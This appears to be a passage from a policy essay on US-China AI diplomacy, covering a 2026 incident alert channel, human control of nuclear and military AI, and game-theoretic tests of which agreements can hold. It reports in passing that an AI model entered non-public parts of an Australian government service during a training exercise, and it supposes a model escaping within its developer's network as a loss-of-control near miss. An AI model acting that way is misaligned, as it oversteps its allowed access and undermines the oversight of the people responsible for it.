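In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi each endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement. Neither country made its policy depend on the other's, and diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

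Governments can have their own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, whatever other governments do. A machine that launched nuclear weapons by mistake could lead to the destruction of the country that built it, while waiting for a human decision takes only minutes. That delay matters little to a country whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack. But a government that expected an attack to kill everyone with the authority to respond might prefer an automatic response, and outsiders would struggle to notice if it installed one.

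The statement is also narrow, since it leaves both countries free to use AI to detect an attack or choose targets. A president who launched missiles because of a false warning from an AI system would not violate it, because he would still have made the decision himself.

### From a protocol to an incident channel

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had announced few details.

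Each country benefits from safeguards that keep dangerous AI abilities from terrorists, at least up to the level that protects its own people. A protocol for sharing methods would make those safeguards cheaper. Taken literally, though, Bessent's words would also require Beijing to stop companies from publishing the most capable open-weight models, since anyone can download them. Beijing has strong economic reasons not to do that, and China's confirmation of a dialogue does not show that it accepted such a limit.

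The September proposal was more specific. On 20 September Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that each government alert the other to AI incidents affecting national security. He kept chip export controls out of it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi agreed to the idea in Washington later that week. Each government then published its own summary, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

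| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

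The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence." The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese summary did not include this claim.

Neither summary obliges a government to report anything. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. By 17 November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

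Bessent described a broader agenda on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary had not listed either subject. Neither government committed to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

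The September summit provides some of the best evidence for the sorting test. Trump agreed to the alert system, which gave up no ground to China. But he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, which might give up ground, because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The competitive loss he wanted to avoid is *a* in the test.

### Why an alert line needs no enforcer

An alert line works only if both governments staff it. Suppose staffing costs each government 1 and a working line is worth 8 to each. If both staff it, each gains 7. A government that staffs it alone loses 1, and one that does not staff it gets nothing. In the sorting test, *k* is 1, *j* is 8 and the other quantities are zero.

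This is an easy stag hunt. A government should take part if it thinks the other is more than 12.5 percent likely to do so, whereas the threshold in the earlier example was 62.5 percent. Neither gains by letting the line go dead while the other relies on it. They mainly have to coordinate on details, such as who answers and what to report, as drivers do on which side of the road to use.

The line would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. If the model had entered a Chinese government network instead, Beijing might have suspected American spying.

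Suppose China thinks such a break-in is 80 percent likely to be an accident and 20 percent likely to be the start of an attack. Each country would lose 10 if China retaliated against an accident, and China would lose an extra 50 if it failed to respond to an attack. On average, China loses 10 by waiting and 8 by retaliating, so it retaliates even though an accident is much more likely. If the United States explains the accident in time, and China believes the explanation, neither country loses the 10.

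The United States could also use the line to pass off an attack as an accident. With these numbers, China should hold back if the chance of an attack is below about 17 percent. If the United States reported every accident and falsely reported half its attacks as accidents, an alert would lower that chance from 20 to 11 percent. China would stop trusting the alerts only if it thought the United States lied about more than 80 percent of its attacks. The United States also has a reason not to lie, because an alert that explains how the model got in would help China shut it out.

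A more likely problem is that governments will not report accidents, because admitting one is embarrassing and may reveal what their models can do. If admitting an accident would do a government 3 units of harm and an unexplained discovery would do 10, reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is above 30 percent. Governments might therefore report break-ins that the other side would notice anyway, but not a model that briefly escaped inside its developer's own network. Such near misses could be valuable early evidence of loss of control. Governments also cannot report what companies hide from them, so the line depends on domestic reporting rules.

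Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, argues that a government could still mistake a technical fault for an attack without shared criteria for alerts and a common understanding of how to respond. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) suggests a definition of a serious incident that includes the theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and a significant loss of control. It also proposes reporting within about 72 hours. That is too slow for a government deciding the same day whether to retaliate, though it may suit a company reporting to a regulator.

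### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said more specifically that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

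The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) says that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

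Bessent left the scope uncertain by referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". Each country has its own reason to keep people in charge of major operations, because it would suffer if a machine's error started a war. Such operations also usually take long enough to prepare that someone has time to approve them.

In a fight between drone swarms, by contrast, a side that waited for a person to approve every shot could lose. A rule covering all military decisions would probably create a prisoner's dilemma, if both governments wanted such a rule. It would also be hard to verify, since an observer watching a drone fire cannot tell whether a person gave the order.

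Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. That is plausible for major operations, because a harmony does not depend on good relations. The two leaders reached their reported understanding only three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

Binding rules on the weapons themselves have met more resistance. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human involvement. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding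 agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Their resistance may be a sign of deadlock. A government that expects to have the best autonomous weapons may prefer a world where everyone builds them. But a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also reject a treaty without inspections, because its rivals could cheat. Offering binding rules with strict inspections would help distinguish the two cases, since only a government that wanted mutual restraint would have reason to accept. This test would be imperfect, because a government might also refuse in order to protect military secrets.

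### What analysts want from the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practices, without bargaining. Experts would compare how they test for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. As in Sheehan's parallel approach, neither side would make its safeguards conditional on the other's. To avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva, each delegation would include senior officials and technical experts.

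This suits a harmony, in which a government may need only better knowledge. It would do less about open-weight models, because MacCarthy and Schonander do not want Washington to press China in the talks to restrict them. They think Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. They accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the governments have rebuilt some trust, but they reject a binding treaty as a goal.

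Even a technical exchange involves some rivalry. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said talks let the United States see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and raised the possibility of exploiting those vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials think the same way, both sides will share less than safety alone would justify.

Singer also wants narrow talks, starting with how to test models for extreme risks. He thinks they have a better chance than in 2024 because China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Singer would still keep some things secret, including specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous and the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive information.

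He rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. The sorting test supports him on safeguards that would benefit China anyway. A slowdown is different, because China might need some compensation, as poorer countries did under the Montreal Protocol. But money for replacing CFCs did not make it easier to cheat, whereas more chips would help China run a secret AI project and so shorten the United States' response window. This objection would be weaker if the chips' use could be verified.

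The Center for American Progress wanted the two governments to discuss the pace of development itself, though it did not expect a treaty. It proposed five outcomes for the September talks:

- an alert line for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing AI development
- a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and control
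- a joint statement by the presidents on the risk of losing control

The governments agreed to set up the alert line, and their new dialogue could host a working group on pace. Their September summaries include none of the other items.

The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted to distinguish such threats from technological competition. Without that distinction, either government can dismiss a proposal to slow down as a trick. Trump described fears of AI as a conspiracy that would help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States. Agreeing on a narrow definition in advance would make it harder to dismiss a real warning this way.

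The Center's working group would also ask each country to explain how it already uses testing and restrictions to control the pace. That would be more informative than another statement of concern, because a country gives something up when it adopts restrictions, and each side could ask for evidence of them. If the race is a stag hunt, the two governments need this kind of evidence before they can trust each other to hold back. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, would go further and seek modest limits on both countries' AI. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, any limits that put a country at a large disadvantage would need monitoring and penalties, which the understandings so far do not include.

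### Do easy topics simply come first?

Diplomats often start with whatever is easiest, so the record of agreements might look the same even if the sorting test were wrong. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, states began with narrow, practical steps and built on them, according to GCSP's article. This explanation partly overlaps with the sorting test, since a promise that needs no enforcement is easier to make. But a topic can be easy for other reasons, such as being harmless or vague.

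The United States and China began with nuclear weapons, terrorists and AI accidents, rather than the climate warnings and disaster relief that the *Qiushi* essay suggested, so the harmlessness of a topic does not explain well what they have agreed.

Vagueness is a stronger rival explanation, because a government could hardly break promises this loose. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin made similar promises on nuclear weapons in Shenzhen, where they declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Washington and Moscow once had nuclear treaties with inspections, so the lack of binding terms on AI may have more to do with the state of diplomacy in 2026 than with AI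 itself.

Trump and Xi still bargain over trade. Their governments have proposed that each cut tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from the other, and they may complete the cuts in December. Tariffs are often a prisoner's dilemma, but each country can see when the other raises them and can respond in kind. The two governments have announced no reciprocal concessions on the pace of AI development, where a breach might stay hidden until it was too late to respond. This contrast fits the sorting test better than it fits a general reluctance to make reciprocal deals, although trade negotiators' far greater experience could also help explain it.

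The explanations differ most about what should happen next. If governments are simply starting with easy topics, cooperating on those should lead them to harder ones. Amodei proposed such a sequence to the UN Security Council in September, according to Roytburg. Governments would start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system.

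The sorting test gives less weight to experience. It predicts that an agreement on pace that requires sacrifice will not last unless governments can detect a breach and respond in time, or fear losing control enough to hold back without inspections. Two years of understandings are too short a record to decide between these views. From November 2024 to November 2026, the promise of human control expanded from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, but neither government gained a way to check whether it was being kept.
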